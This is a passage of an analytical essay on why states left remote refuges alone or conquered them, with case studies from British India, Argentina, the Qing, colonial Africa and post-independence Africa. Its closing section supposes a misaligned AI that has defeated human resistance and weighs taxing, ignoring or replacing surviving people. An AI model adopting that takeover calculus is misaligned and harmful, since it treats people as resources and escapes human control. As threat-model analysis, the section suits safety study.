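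A second bias, which is harder to remove, is that a list of finds contains mostly places people could already reach, since somebody has to reach a place to find gold in it. Custer could report gold because 1,000 soldiers could ride into the Black Hills, and the miners who followed could travel the same way. Deposits in country that nobody could enter stayed unknown. The list will therefore favour the cost account even if many other refuges survived because states could not get in.

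A fairer test would use modern geological maps to list every deposit that lay under a refuge, including those nobody knew about at the time, and record when outsiders first learned of each one and what they did in the next thirty years. For the Amazon, researchers could also use satellite images to see which deposits on protected land have attracted miners, and compare mining before and after each change of government.

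## What happened when people in refuges raided their neighbours

Some of the peoples whom states pursued hardest lived on poor land without gold or oil and raided richer neighbours for cattle, captives and goods. Under the decision rule, a refuge that yields nothing can still be worth entering if doing so removes a threat. Governments in India and China spent far more on dealing with raiders than they could hope to collect from them in taxes.

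### Raids and expeditions on the North-West Frontier

When the East India Company annexed the Punjab in 1849, it gained a border of about 700 miles with the Pashtun tribes in the mountains towards Afghanistan. According to the National Army Museum's *The North-West Frontier*, the British ruled part of the region directly and left the rest, the tribal area, without colonial courts, police or taxes. People in the tribal area supplemented a meagre living by raiding the plains and charging caravans to use the mountain passes.

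British officials usually tried milder measures before sending an army. An article from one of Charles Dickens's magazines, on the website Dickens Journals Online, describes the steps they took after Wazir raiders seized some cattle and a woman. Officials ordered the chief to return them and imposed a fine. If he refused, they barred the tribe from selling goods in British territory, expelled members already there and perhaps kept a few leading men as hostages, with an expedition as the last resort.

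The troops burned villages and destroyed crops and water tanks until the tribe paid compensation or handed over wanted men. Critics called this "butcher and bolt". *An Ever Present Danger* (Matthews 2010) quotes an 1855 defence of the practice by the British official Richard Temple. Temple thought that everyone in the villages took part in the fighting, so sparing the villages made no more sense than sparing an enemy's arsenals.

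Matthews counts fifteen major expeditions between 1849 and 1857. An official return cited in a question in Hansard (1908) lists 110 military operations by India between 1848 and 1898, more than two a year, though this covers all of India's borders. Many expeditions went back to the same places. The *Chronological list of North West Frontier Campaigns*, compiled by the family-history society FIBIS, records expeditions to the Miranzai Valley in 1851, 1853 and 1856, and against the Mohmand tribe in 1851–52, 1854 and 1855.

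Between expeditions, the government also had to guard the border. By 1855 it had built 15 forts and 50 outposts and stationed about 23,600 soldiers in the Punjab, but raiders still got through.

Its accounts did not show the cost of individual operations until about 1870, as a minister explained in Hansard (1900). The later figures below come from parliamentary questions and answers and are in Rx, a unit of ten rupees.

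| Operations | Cost (Rx) |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1878–83 | 18,190,132 |
| Beyond the west and north-west frontiers, 1884–85 | 159,116 |
| The same, 1885–86 | 2,121,086 |
| The same, 1888–89 | 116,055 |
| The same, 1889–90 | 4,825 |
| The same, 1890–91 | 143,730 |
| North-West Frontier, 1897–98 | about 4,000,000 |

Spending beyond the frontiers, as listed in Hansard, averaged about Rx 106,000 a year in the four cheaper years. The fifth year was more expensive, probably because Britain came close to war with Russia in 1885. The war in Afghanistan cost 170 times that average, according to figures in another Hansard question. Even the frontier rising of 1897–98 was expected to cost 38 times the average, based on the India secretary's estimate of £2,541,000 in Hansard. A government choosing between one more small expedition and a full-scale war would therefore usually choose the expedition.

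Indian taxpayers paid for most of this. In 1898 the MP Samuel Smith told Parliament that frontier wars, including those in Afghanistan, had cost nearly Rx 70 million in twenty years, while millions of Indians lived close to famine (Hansard). Smith wanted Britain to pay a share, so he had reason to choose a high figure. But he was right that the spending continued partly because the politicians in London who approved it did not have to raise the money from their own voters.

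### Whether to withdraw or stay

British officials argued for decades about whether to keep withdrawing after each expedition. Supporters of the "close border" policy wanted as little to do with the tribal area as possible. They remembered the British occupation of Kabul, which ended in January 1842 when 4,500 soldiers and about 12,000 camp followers tried to march back to the fort at Jalalabad. Afghan tribesmen destroyed the column, and a single wounded doctor reached the fort a week later. If Russia invaded India, these officials preferred to wait on the Indus and let the Russians struggle with the mountains and the tribes first.

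Supporters of the "forward" policy wanted the British to hold the passes themselves. Their view prevailed from the late 1870s, and the army built roads and forts in tribal territory. In 1897 most of the frontier tribes rose against the British, partly because they feared annexation. The government sent over 34,000 combat troops, 19,000 support personnel and 34,000 pack animals against the Afridi and Orakzai tribes alone. The force suffered more than 1,000 casualties, and the government did not annex the Afridis' land afterwards.

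Winston Churchill took part in the fighting of 1897 as a young lieutenant and wrote a book about it. In a chapter reprinted as *Coalition with Primitives, 1897 / The Riddle of the Frontier* (2010), he judged that trade from the frontier valleys would never cover a twentieth of the military expense of keeping order there. Toye (2011), in *'The riddle of the frontier'*, finds that his war journalism still strongly supported the forward policy of advancing into the frontier, although historians have often taken him for an opponent of it. Churchill thought occupying the valleys outright would be best, but "we have neither the troops nor the money to carry it out", so he settled for a gradual advance with subsidies and small expeditions.

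Raiding only partly explains the loss. The retired general John Adye wrote *Indian Frontier Policy* during the rising to argue against advancing further. He thought that fear of Russia had influenced British policy more than the tribes' conduct had, and that it had led to costly and sometimes unjust expeditions. He was probably right about the later forts and garrisons. But the army was already sending almost two major expeditions a year in the 1850s, when Russia was still far from India, so raiding alone could bring British troops into the hills.

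From about 1900 the government pulled most regular troops out of the tribal area and left local militias to police it. Relations with Russia had improved, and officials no longer wanted to spend so much on land that brought in little. In 1907 raids by the Zakka Khel, a section of the Afridis, became serious again. Frontier officials wanted to occupy the Bazar Valley, where many of the Zakka Khel lived. The government in London approved an expedition in 1908 but ruled out any occupation.

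That policy did not last either. In 1919 a war with Afghanistan and related frontier fighting cost an estimated £14 million, according to Hansard (1919). In the 1920s the army built roads through Waziristan, a mountainous district in the south of the tribal area, and stationed regular troops there. Raids and expeditions continued until the British left India in 1947, nearly a century after the first expedition.

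### One large expense or many small ones

Punishing raiders costs a government little each time, but the government has to keep doing it indefinitely. Whether this costs less than conquering them depends on how far ahead the government looks, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose raids do damage worth 2 a year. The state spends 4 a year on guarding the border, and every five years it sends a punitive expedition that costs 20, which averages 4 a year. The total is 10 a year. Conquest would cost 120 at once, and governing the refuge would then cost 4 a year more than it yields in taxes, but conquest would end the raids and the need for border guards.

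| Period | Total cost of punishing | Total cost of conquering and governing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 160 |
| 20 years | 200 | 200 |
| 50 years | 500 | 320 |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 520 |

The refuge never yields a profit, but a government that expects to be there in fifty years loses less by conquering it than by continuing to punish raids. If the government cares only about the next ten years, punishment is the better choice.

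Borrowing costs matter too, because a state has to pay for conquest in advance. In this example, conquest costs 120 and saves 6 a year. A state that borrows the 120 at 3 per cent pays 3.6 a year in interest and comes out ahead, but at 8 per cent it pays 9.6, which is more than it saves.

If the inhabitants keep fighting after the conquest and governing them costs 11 a year, conquest is never worthwhile, however patient the government is. British officials had good reason to expect the Pashtuns to keep fighting. A ruthless state can lower the yearly cost, which doesn't include the inhabitants' lives, by driving them out or killing them, so that nobody is left to govern or to raid.

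### The Lushai Hills

In the Lushai Hills, now the Indian state of Mizoram, the British went from punishing raids to governing the hills within twenty years. Early in 1871 Lushai raiders attacked the tea-growing districts to the north and took captives, including a six-year-old girl named Mary Winchester. That December the government sent two columns into the hills. They recovered the girl, defeated several chiefs and left after about ten weeks. FIBIS's *Lushai Expedition* lists some of the terms: the chiefs had to give officials free access to their villages, return captured guns and pay a fine that included two elephant tusks and a set of war gongs.

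The army could hardly have done much more with the force it had. The Spectator reported in 1873 that only about 400 men, a sixth of the total, were available for service when the northern column reached its farthest point. The others had stayed behind to guard the supply line.

The expedition was worthwhile by the standards of the North-West Frontier, because it brought relative peace for most of two decades. But in 1888 raiders killed a British lieutenant named Stewart while he was surveying a road near the southern edge of the hills. The government sent 3,608 troops in November 1889, this time intending some of them to stay. A dispatch in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, lists a chain of military posts to ensure "complete pacification" among the aims. Britain then annexed the hills.

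The journey was still hard. Sickness almost crippled the columns that marched in from Burma, according to the same dispatch. The expedition lost 81 men and sent home another 916 as invalids, a quarter of the force.

The country around the hills had changed more. Britain annexed Upper Burma in 1886, so the Lushai and neighbouring Chin hills, once on the outer edge of British India, now lay between two British territories. Raiders could strike on either side, and officials wanted roads across. Tea planters had been clearing land closer to the hills, which gave raiders more to attack. The government also had rivals to consider, because France was expanding in Southeast Asia and China was active near the Burmese border.

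Conquest also took far fewer troops here than on the North-West Frontier. A 1901 census counted 82,434 people in the Lushai Hills, whereas the Pashtun tribes had more than 100,000 armed men, according to Matthews. The combat force that Britain sent against the Afridis and Orakzais in 1897 was more than nine times as large as the whole Chin-Lushai expedition.

Even so, the fighting continued after the annexation. Lushai chiefs rebelled within months, killed the first political officer in the north and resisted until 1895. Commanders tended to announce success too early. One reported in The Gazette that his season's work had stopped raids for slaves and heads on Upper Burma's western border "for ever", but some of the Chins rebelled in 1892.

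### Argentina's ditch and Roca's campaign

In Argentina the raiders lived on open grassland, the pampas, rather than in mountains. Mapuche and other Indigenous horsemen took cattle from ranches in Buenos Aires province and drove them about 1,000 kilometres to Chile, where merchants traded weapons, food and alcohol for them. They carried out some of their largest raids in the summer of 1875–76, and estimates of the cattle they took run into the hundreds of thousands.

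Adolfo Alsina, the minister of war, responded in 1876 by moving the frontier forward and digging a ditch along it, about three metres wide, with some 80 small forts beside it. Workers finished roughly 370 of the planned 600 or so kilometres. A rider could cross the ditch fairly quickly, but getting thousands of stolen cattle across took much longer, which gave soldiers time to catch up. The new frontier also took away good pasture that the raiders had used. It made raiding harder but did not stop large raids in 1876 and 1877.

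Alsina died at the end of 1877, and General Julio Argentino Roca replaced him. Roca thought the ditch was absurd. He wrote that only a weak people would use walls to keep out its enemies, and that walls had not saved the Chinese from conquest. He proposed attacking the Indigenous groups in their own country and moving the frontier to the Río Negro, a deep river that fewer soldiers could guard.

In October 1878 Congress voted 1.6 million pesos for the campaign and decided to raise the money by selling the land before the army had taken it. It authorised 4,000 bonds at 400 pesos each, and holders could exchange each one for a square league (2,500 hectares) of conquered land, a price of 16 centavos per hectare. About 8.5 million hectares eventually went to 391 people under this law, an average of nearly 22,000 hectares each. In terms of the invented example, Argentina did not have to wait twenty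 years for conquest to pay, because investors covered the initial expense.

Roca's troops attacked Indigenous camps during 1878. In April 1879 about 6,000 soldiers set out in five columns, and they reached the Río Negro the following month. The official report on the campaign gave these figures:

| | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Fighting men killed | 1,313 |
| Fighting men captured | 1,271 |
| Women, children and other non-fighters captured | 10,513 |
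| People who submitted | 1,049 |

Almost nine in ten of the captives were not fighters. The authorities broke up many families and sent people away to work as servants and labourers. The army had its own reasons for reporting these numbers, which leave out people who died later of hunger or disease.

The raids were serious enough that ranchers would probably have demanded some military action even if nobody had wanted the land. But security alone does not explain how far the government went. By the end of 1878, before the main advance, the army had captured several of the most important chiefs, so the threat was already much smaller. The army then campaigned south of the Río Negro until the mid-1880s, in country from which few raiders had come. Argentina also wanted to occupy Patagonia before Chile did, since Chile had its own claims there.

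The two motives, security and land, reinforced each other, because nobody would pay much for a ranch that raiders could burn. But they would lead a government to act differently. A government that wants only security can end its campaign when the raids stop, or pay the raiders to stay at home, as Argentine governments had often done. A government that has already sold the land has to remove the people living on it, even if they are peaceful.

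### The destruction of the Zunghars

Roca's example of the Chinese walls was more than a century out of date. The Manchus, who came from beyond the walls, had conquered China in the seventeenth century and founded the Qing dynasty. In the 1750s the Qing ended the threat from the western steppe by destroying the Zunghars (also spelled Dzungars), a Mongol people whose empire had fought long wars against them. Those wars had led the Qing to rebuild their finances and administration.

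Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) gives the fullest account in English of the wars between the Qing and the Zunghars. He argues that for a long time Qing armies could beat the Zunghars but could not stay on the steppe long enough to destroy them. When the Kangxi emperor marched into Mongolia in 1696, his army won a major battle but had food for only about three months. The Zunghars could retreat and recover, much as the Igorots did in Luzon, though over far greater distances. In 1731 they heavily defeated a Qing army, and at the end of that decade the two sides agreed on a truce and regulated trade.

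By the 1750s the Qing had largely solved the problem of feeding their armies. Trade in north-western China had grown enough for officials to buy grain there in bulk. They moved it through a chain of depots along the Gansu corridor, a strip of farmland between mountains and desert, to bases near Zunghar territory. Treaties with Russia had also made it harder for the Zunghars to find an ally to the north.

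Then the Zunghars fell into civil war. The Qianlong emperor sent about 54,000 men west in 1755, more than half of them Mongols, and they took the country with little fighting. He planned at first to rule indirectly, dividing the Zunghars among four khans so that no one ruler could threaten him again. Amursana, a Zunghar prince who had helped the invasion, wanted to rule all the Zunghars and revolted within months.

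Qianlong now ordered his commanders to show no mercy. They killed men who could fight, including many who had surrendered, and gave women and children to other peoples as servants. Perdue calls this a deliberate policy of extermination, meant to solve the problem of the north-western frontier for good.

Nobody knows how many Zunghars died. The usual starting point is the Chinese historian Wei Yuan, who wrote in the 1840s, almost ninety years later. He thought that about 40 per cent had died of smallpox, 30 per cent had died at the hands of the army and 20 per cent had fled to the Russians or the Kazakhs. If the population was 600,000, a common estimate, these shares mean:

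| What happened | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Died of smallpox | 40% | 240,000 |
| Killed by Qing forces | 30% | 180,000 |
| Fled | 20% | 120,000 |
| Remainder, mostly captive women and children | 10% | 60,000 |

This gives 420,000 deaths. Other estimates range from about that number to 800,000. They are not fully independent, since several apply Wei Yuan's shares, or something close to them, to different guesses about the original population. The share of deaths from smallpox is also uncertain, and war would have made the epidemic worse by driving people from their homes and herds. But the evidence that the Zunghars ceased to exist as a political community is very strong.

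Judged by revenue, the conquest was a poor investment. By Qing figures, the campaigns, including the conquest of the oasis towns to the south, cost more than 33 million taels of silver, a large part of a year's revenue. The garrisons then needed silver from the rest of China every year. Qianlong told critics that the empire saved money because it no longer had to keep so many troops on the old frontier, an argument the historian James Millward calls the "forward defense dividend". Qianlong had good reason to exaggerate the saving, but he was making the same comparison as in the invented example, between an endless yearly expense and one large expense followed by a smaller yearly one.

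The timing also suggests that Qianlong was thinking about the long term. He attacked when civil war had made the Zunghars weaker than they had been for generations. A ruler concerned only with the next few years might have left them to fight one another. Qianlong seems to have expected them to recover eventually, and to have seen a chance to prevent it.

### Refuges that stayed quiet, paid tribute or served as a buffer

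The same emperor treated the Kazakhs, nomads to the west of the Zunghars, differently. In 1757 the Kazakh leader Ablai acknowledged Qing authority. His people sent tribute and exchanged horses for Chinese cloth, and the Qing appointed no officials to govern them. The Kazakhs lived on the same kind of land and were even farther from Beijing. The Qing had less reason to fear them and benefited from having friendly people on the new frontier.

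Relations varied in the same way within Waziristan. Beattie's (1997) thesis, *Tribe and State in Waziristan 1849-1883*, contrasts the Mahsuds, whose raids the British increasingly saw as a problem, with many of the Darwesh Khel Wazirs, who got on relatively well with the British. Some of the Wazirs had begun to graze flocks and farm in the British district of Bannu, which gave them something to lose and let British officials put pressure on them without marching into the mountains. The arrangement was fragile, though, and clumsy handling by officials led to a serious crisis in 1870.

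Even where raids continued, paying a subsidy could be cheaper than conquest. Suppose that in the invented example a subsidy of 3 a year stops the raids and lets the state cut spending on its border guard to 2. The state then spends 5 a year, only 1 more than the cost of governing, so it would need 120 years to recover the cost of conquest.

Subsidies also rewarded people for being dangerous. In 1850 Afridis attacked British engineers who were building a road through the Kohat Pass, although the government already paid the tribe to keep the pass safe. Troops destroyed villages in response, but the National Army Museum reports that peace returned only when the government raised the subsidy. In 1877 the Jowaki Afridis started raiding after officials proposed to cut their payment. The government might therefore pay a tribe that could do moderate harm not to raid, but it had no such reason to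 pay one that had never raided anybody.

Such bargains also needed someone who could enforce them. The Mahsuds were strongly egalitarian, and their leaders could not easily stop a group of young men from raiding. Beattie says the British responded by holding the whole tribe responsible and paying indirect subsidies, which improved matters in the 1870s. But the tribe was divided, and in 1879, during the Second Afghan War, a tribal army burned the British town of Tank. The lack of a ruler made the Mahsuds hard to govern, as the self-government account predicts. It also made the British more likely to punish people who had taken no part in a raid.

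The tribal area as a whole probably benefited from its position between India and Afghanistan. Officials who favoured the close border policy thought independent tribes would slow a Russian army at no expense to Britain. As long as that view prevailed, the government had a reason to leave the tribes in place.

Nobody has counted how many refuges survived because they did not raid their neighbours, since peaceful refuges left few records. Staying peaceful did not protect a refuge from a state that wanted its land. Valentín Sayhueque, an Indigenous leader in northern Patagonia, had a peace treaty with Argentina and mostly stayed out of the raiding. The army still invaded to take his territory, and he surrendered on 1 January 1885.

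## Claims without control in colonial Africa

Argentina occupied Patagonia partly to keep Chile out, and in the 1880s and 1890s European governments claimed much of the African interior for a similar reason. They often expected to lose money governing this land but did not want a rival to have it. A rival could shut out their merchants, block the route to a colony they already held, or profit from minerals not yet discovered.

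Whether such a claim made sense depended on what a government had to do to keep it. The sparse district in the earlier example lost 6,480 coins a year under full administration, but with a mine it would have earned 1,520 a year. Suppose prospectors have one chance in twenty of finding that mine. At 5 per cent interest, an income of 1,520 a year is worth about 30,400 coins, so the chance of finding the mine is worth 1,520.

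A king without rivals has no reason to claim the district yet, because he can wait to see whether anyone finds a mine. If a rival will otherwise take it, the king should be willing to pay up to 1,520 coins for the claim, and a treaty and a flag might cost only 500. But if other states recognised his claim only while he fully administered the district, he would lose more than four times its value in the first year. Whether land is worth claiming can therefore depend on how much control other states expect.

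### What the Berlin Act required

The European powers discussed this standard at a conference in Berlin. Fourteen governments, none from sub-Saharan Africa, signed the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. Most of it deals with trade and shipping on the Congo and Niger rivers, and only Articles 34 and 35 set conditions for claiming land.

Article 34 required any power that took new land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied "to protect existing rights" and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit. Lawyers call this requirement effective occupation.

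The duty was light. It covered only the coast, and a customs post with some police could probably satisfy it. Article 34 mentions protectorates but Article 35 does not, so a government could argue that it did not have to establish any particular level of authority in a protectorate. Neither article required a government to tax, count or meet the inhabitants.

Other parts of the Act changed the costs and returns of holding a colony. The powers agreed that colonies in a large free-trade zone around the Congo could stay neutral if their owners went to war elsewhere. This would have saved the expense of defending them, but the powers fought there anyway in 1914. The Act also banned import duties in the zone. Until the powers relaxed the ban, five years after the Act, a government that took land there could not pay for officials by taxing imports.

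### Treaties and maps in the interior

Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that Germany and France disputed how far the principle of effective occupation should reach. Because the Act covered only coasts, European powers later often claimed inland territory without showing that they controlled it.

A claim often began with treaties in which African leaders accepted a European power's protection, sometimes without understanding what they had signed. The German adventurer Carl Peters collected several such treaties in what is now Tanzania over a few weeks in late 1884. Germany declared the area under its protection the day after the Berlin conference ended.

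Treaties like these did not bind other European governments, which therefore negotiated borders with one another. In August 1890 Britain and France divided their spheres of influence with a line from Say, on the Niger, to Barruwa, on Lake Chad. Neither governed the territory along it. Lord Salisbury said France's share, much of it desert, was what a farmer would call very light land. He also joked that the powers had been giving each other mountains, rivers and lakes without knowing exactly where they were.

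An agreement of this kind kept a rival out without garrisons. It gave each government a recognised title to territory it did not govern, sometimes called paper sovereignty. Where the powers had not agreed on a border, they raced to send men to the disputed territory. A small French party spent about two years crossing Africa to reach Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, and withdrew after a much larger British force arrived. Once rivals had settled a border, they had less reason to keep soldiers in remote places.

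### How little authority a tribunal asked for

A later dispute over Palmas, or Miangas, a small island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia, shows how low the legal standard could be in remote places. The United States thought it had acquired the island from Spain with the rest of the Philippines in 1898, but when the American general Leonard Wood visited in January 1906, he learned that the Dutch considered it theirs. The two governments eventually asked a Swiss lawyer, Max Huber, to decide, and his award appears as the *Island of Palmas case* (1928) in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards.

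The Americans argued that Spain had discovered the island and that it belonged geographically to the Philippines. Huber held that discovery gave a state at most a provisional claim, which it had to complete by occupying the place, and that being close to an island gave it no title at all. He awarded Palmas to the Netherlands because it had displayed its authority there continuously and peacefully. The evidence for this was thin:

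| Date | Evidence about Dutch authority on Palmas |
|---|---|
| 1701 | The Dutch East India Company's rules on criminal justice for a vassal state cover the island |
| 1726 | A governor reports a decision on which of two vassal states 80 people from the island belong to |
| 1726–1825 | No documents about the island in particular |
| 1889 | A Dutch official confirms the appointment of a headman |
| 1895 | A Dutch official visits and believes that he is the first to do so |
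| 1896 | Officials give the headman a Dutch coat of arms |
| 1898 | A Dutch naval ship calls twice |

The Dutch also produced a list of 88 men on the island who each owed one florin in tax. The islanders sold goods on larger islands to get the money. Huber thought that acts of sovereignty over a small and distant island "cannot be expected to be frequent". He also accepted that neighbouring states could agree on borders through barely explored interiors, even where they exercised hardly any authority. The line from Say to Barruwa was set by an agreement of this kind.

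Huber did require some authority, and the Americans lost because nobody could show that Spain had ever exercised any there. His award came decades after the partition of Africa, and he noted that the Berlin rule on notification applied only to Africa. The award is therefore better evidence of the general legal standard than of what governments had to do in Africa in the 1890s.

The two governments had asked Huber only which of them owned the island, so the islanders could not have won. The legal test was whether a state had displayed enough authority to defeat another state's claim, which could require very little authority over the people who lived there.

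### Ruling through chiefs

European powers governed their African colonies with few officials. By a common estimate, Britain had about 1,200 administrative officers for some 43 million people in its African colonies in the late 1930s, or about one for every 36,000.

French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies, had eight governors with their staffs and about 120 district administrators, according to the economist Elise Huillery, quoted in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*. The federation had around 13 million people in 1920 and covered 4.7 million square kilometres, according to Cogneau and Mo's *Enforcing Colonial Rule* (2024). On average, each district administrator was responsible for more than 100,000 people and an area almost as large as Switzerland. Because districts also had subdivisions, this ratio leaves out some junior officials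 and is not directly comparable with the British one.

Colonial governments had so few officials that they had to rely on indirect rule through local leaders. In northern Nigeria, the British left Muslim emirs in charge of courts and tax collection, supervised by a British resident, and let them keep part of the revenue for local government. The emirs already had officials and tax records, so this cost Britain little.

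Indirect rule worked badly among the Igbo, who mostly had no comparable rulers. The British gave selected men warrants to act as chiefs, with powers that Igbo councils had never allowed one person to hold. In 1929 thousands of women, who feared the government was about to tax them, attacked the courts where these chiefs sat. Soldiers and police killed about fifty of them, and the government later replaced many of the warrant chiefs with councils. The self-government account predicts this kind of difficulty.

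### Who paid for colonial rule

Colonial governments also tried to make their African subjects pay for being governed. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, calculated that French West Africa took an average of 0.29 per cent of France's public spending between 1844 and 1957. Conquest and pacification accounted for 80 per cent of this cost, and central administration in Paris for another 4 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent, less than 0.05 per cent of French public spending, went on subsidies to the colonies.

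From 1907 to 1957, France provided only about 2 per cent of the federation's public revenue, and local taxpayers supplied almost all the rest. French officials earned French salaries plus an allowance for living abroad. By Huillery's figures, the governors, their staffs and the district administrators together took more than 13 per cent of local public spending. A colony that had to cover its own costs could not afford many officials at that price.

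Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, extended this work to nearly the whole French empire of the period, including Algeria and Indochina. They express French spending as a share of the country's GDP rather than its public budget:

| Period | French spending on the empire (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| 1833–69 | 0.4 |
| 1870–1919 | 0.5 |
| 1920–39 | 0.6 |
| 1946–62 | 3.2 |

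The average for the whole period was 1.3 per cent, of which 82 per cent was military. These figures exclude military spending during the Second World War, for which too many records are missing. They also exclude what France took from its subjects in taxes and labour.

France conquered most of its African territory in the second of these periods, while spending about half a per cent of GDP on the empire, so conquest cost French taxpayers fairly little. Colonial spending became heavy only after 1945, mainly because of the independence wars in Indochina and Algeria.

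European states had already defeated the African armies that stood in their way, but then spent very little of their own taxpayers' money on ruling the land. This supports the cost account as an explanation of how they governed. The cost account explains the partition itself less well, because the low return did not stop governments from conquering places they had little wish to administer.

A defender of the decision rule can reply that it includes the value of forestalling rivals, and that low legal standards and African recruits made claims inexpensive. This is reasonable, but it implies that poverty protected a refuge only while no rivals were competing for it. It also does not explain why France spent over 3 per cent of its GDP on the empire after 1945. The roughly one million European settlers in Algeria gave France one strong motive. Like the Romans in Appian's history, French leaders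 may also have thought it dishonourable to give up subjects who cost more than they returned.

### Forced labour and taxation

A small administration could still demand a great deal from people. Herbst and others had described African colonial governments as cheap administrations with limited ambitions, while other scholars had called them powerful despotisms. Cogneau and Mo gathered district records for 1919 to 1949 from six of the eight colonies of French West Africa. They tested how well officials enforced military conscription and the head tax, a fixed sum that each liable person owed.

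Each year the war ministry in Paris set a number of conscripts, and governors divided it among the colonies and then the districts. District administrators listed the young men with the help of local chiefs and called them for a medical examination. Three quarters of the eligible men counted as unfit and another fifth stayed away. The districts still almost always met their targets, which were low enough to fill from the remaining men.

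To measure compliance with the head tax, Cogneau and Mo estimated how many people in each district were liable, multiplied this number by the local tax rate and compared the result with what officials collected. They found that officials collected over 80 per cent of the tax owed, even under their most cautious assumptions about population. Colonial censuses were crude, so the number of liable people comes from a demographic model and the exact compliance rate is uncertain.

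The government also demanded unpaid work. In 1925 civilians in the six colonies did about 20 million days of forced labour, or 8.5 days for each eligible man. Conscripted soldiers served roughly another 7 million days.

Sharp tax increases made protests more likely, so officials avoided large rises in districts that already paid high rates. They charged more in places they thought were richer, especially near ports and railways, but largely ignored local disasters, including a severe drought in 1938.

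A government that could collect taxes and recruits from most settled districts could probably have run more schools and courts there if it had been willing to pay for them. Its limited presence therefore looks more like a choice about spending than an inability to reach people.

But this conclusion may not apply to the places most likely to have been refuges. Cogneau and Mo left out Mauritania and Niger, where most people were nomads or semi-nomads. Nomads owed no military service and paid a tax on their cattle instead of the head tax. In the colonies the study covers, some people escaped conscription by moving to the British Gold Coast, where the army relied on volunteers.

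A state with few officials could also be very violent. The Berlin Act committed the powers to look after the moral and material well-being of the people of the Congo basin. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium then forced villagers in much of the basin to collect rubber, and took hostages or killed people when villages brought in too little. As on the Putumayo, a few armed men could force people to work across a large area that nobody governed in any ordinary sense.

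### Fixed borders after independence

When African colonies became independent, mostly from the late 1950s onwards, their new governments inherited the colonial borders. Herbst argues in *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa* that African rulers have found these borders a great asset. Critics have often called them a weakness, because Europeans drew them in a hurry and paid little attention to the people who lived there.

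Herbst calls a border a "buffer mechanism", meaning something that shields a ruler from outside pressure. Frederick the Great of Prussia described frontier fortresses as the "mighty nails" that hold a ruler's provinces together. The fortresses kept rivals out and strengthened the ruler's hold on the people nearby. An African president whose neighbours accepted the border did not have to pay for such fortresses. Herbst also counts rules on currency exchange and citizenship as buffers.

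The independence movements had few links with the countryside either. Herbst quotes the political scientist Aristide Zolberg, who compared them to creatures with "a relatively large head in the capital" and rudimentary limbs. In Herbst's view, the new leaders took over states that suited the way they already conducted politics.

Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, explain how a state can survive without controlling its territory. They distinguish statehood in fact, which requires a government that can enforce its decisions, from statehood in law, which other states grant by recognising it. They thought that Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda were not states in 1981 by Max Weber's definition, which requires a monopoly of force. Yet no state in black Africa had broken up through war or lost territory to another country since independence.

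Jackson and Rosberg's best comparison is between Transkei and Lesotho. South Africa declared Transkei, one of its black "homelands", independent, but no other country recognised it. Lesotho, a former British territory surrounded by South Africa, became a full member of the international community. They thought Transkei was as much a state in fact as some other African territories, but had no standing in law. The kingdom of Buganda declared independence in 1960, two years before the rest of Uganda, but nobody recognised it and it stayed a region of Uganda.

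African governments supported this system because most of them feared secession. In 1963 they founded the Organization of African Unity, which accepted the colonial borders and forbade interference in other members' affairs. A government that helped rebels in a neighbouring country risked its neighbour doing the same. At the founding meeting, the Kenyan delegation said that Somalis who did not want to live in Kenya were free to leave but could not take Kenyan territory with them.

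Jackson and Rosberg point out that some African armies did cross borders, so military weakness alone does not explain why the borders survived. Tanzanian troops invaded Uganda and overthrew Idi Amin in 1979 but did not annex the country. Rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and 1978. President Mobutu's army could not stop them, and he kept the province with help from Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. When Somalia seized part of Ethiopia in 1977, the Soviet Union dropped its Somali ally and armed the Ethiopians.

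Later events mostly fit their argument. Eritrea became independent in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011, but each did so after the government it was leaving had agreed to a referendum. Somaliland governed itself for decades without recognition from any UN member.

Herbst's claim that secure borders gave states less reason to govern is harder to test. African administrations expanded after independence despite secure borders and shrank when revenue fell, which suggests that money also mattered. Foreign support could also make neglect easier. Jackson and Rosberg cite Zaire, where by one estimate the governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 per cent of the national budget while other countries kept helping the government survive.

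A fixed border gave a government less reason to occupy a refuge inside it, but the government kept the legal right to enter whenever it found minerals there or wanted to pursue rebels. The people living there could rarely count on another state to object.

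## Whether a capable AI would leave remote populations alone

Suppose a misaligned AI, far more capable than the systems of 2026, has defeated organised human resistance. It controls the power stations, factories and communications that still work. Scattered groups of people survive in mountains, forests and deserts, and on small islands. They have no army, and no outside power will object to what the AI does.

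Nobody has observed a capable AI deciding whether to leave remote populations alone, so the evidence consists of arguments about the AI's goals and the resources its actions would require. The decision rule for states is a useful way to organise these arguments. It weighs the revenue a state would gain, the threats it would remove and the rivals it would forestall against the resources needed for control. An AI could weigh the same four factors, but most would be much larger or smaller than they are for a state.

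### Labour, land and matter

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economists' theories of predatory rulers to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The model's AI cares nothing for people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. People have little reason to produce more if it takes everything at once, but it can get an income every year by taking only a share, as a king taxes farmers.

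Suppose taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 30 every year. By the fifth year the AI has collected more by taxing. In Thompson's model it will tax if it values next year's income at 78 per cent or more of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

People in a refuge often produce little beyond what they eat. Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to rob such people. If it is patient, it pays them in advance to produce more. If it is impatient, it ignores them, because it can use its energy and attention better elsewhere. The second case is close to the cost account, and to Appian's story of emperors who turned away nations too poor to be useful.

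The model assumes that human output remains valuable. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that even if the AI is better than people at mining zinc, its computing power may be worth more on other tasks, so it leaves the mining to them. But people also use land, water and energy. If the AI can build a machine that mines more zinc with the same resources, it gains by replacing the miners.

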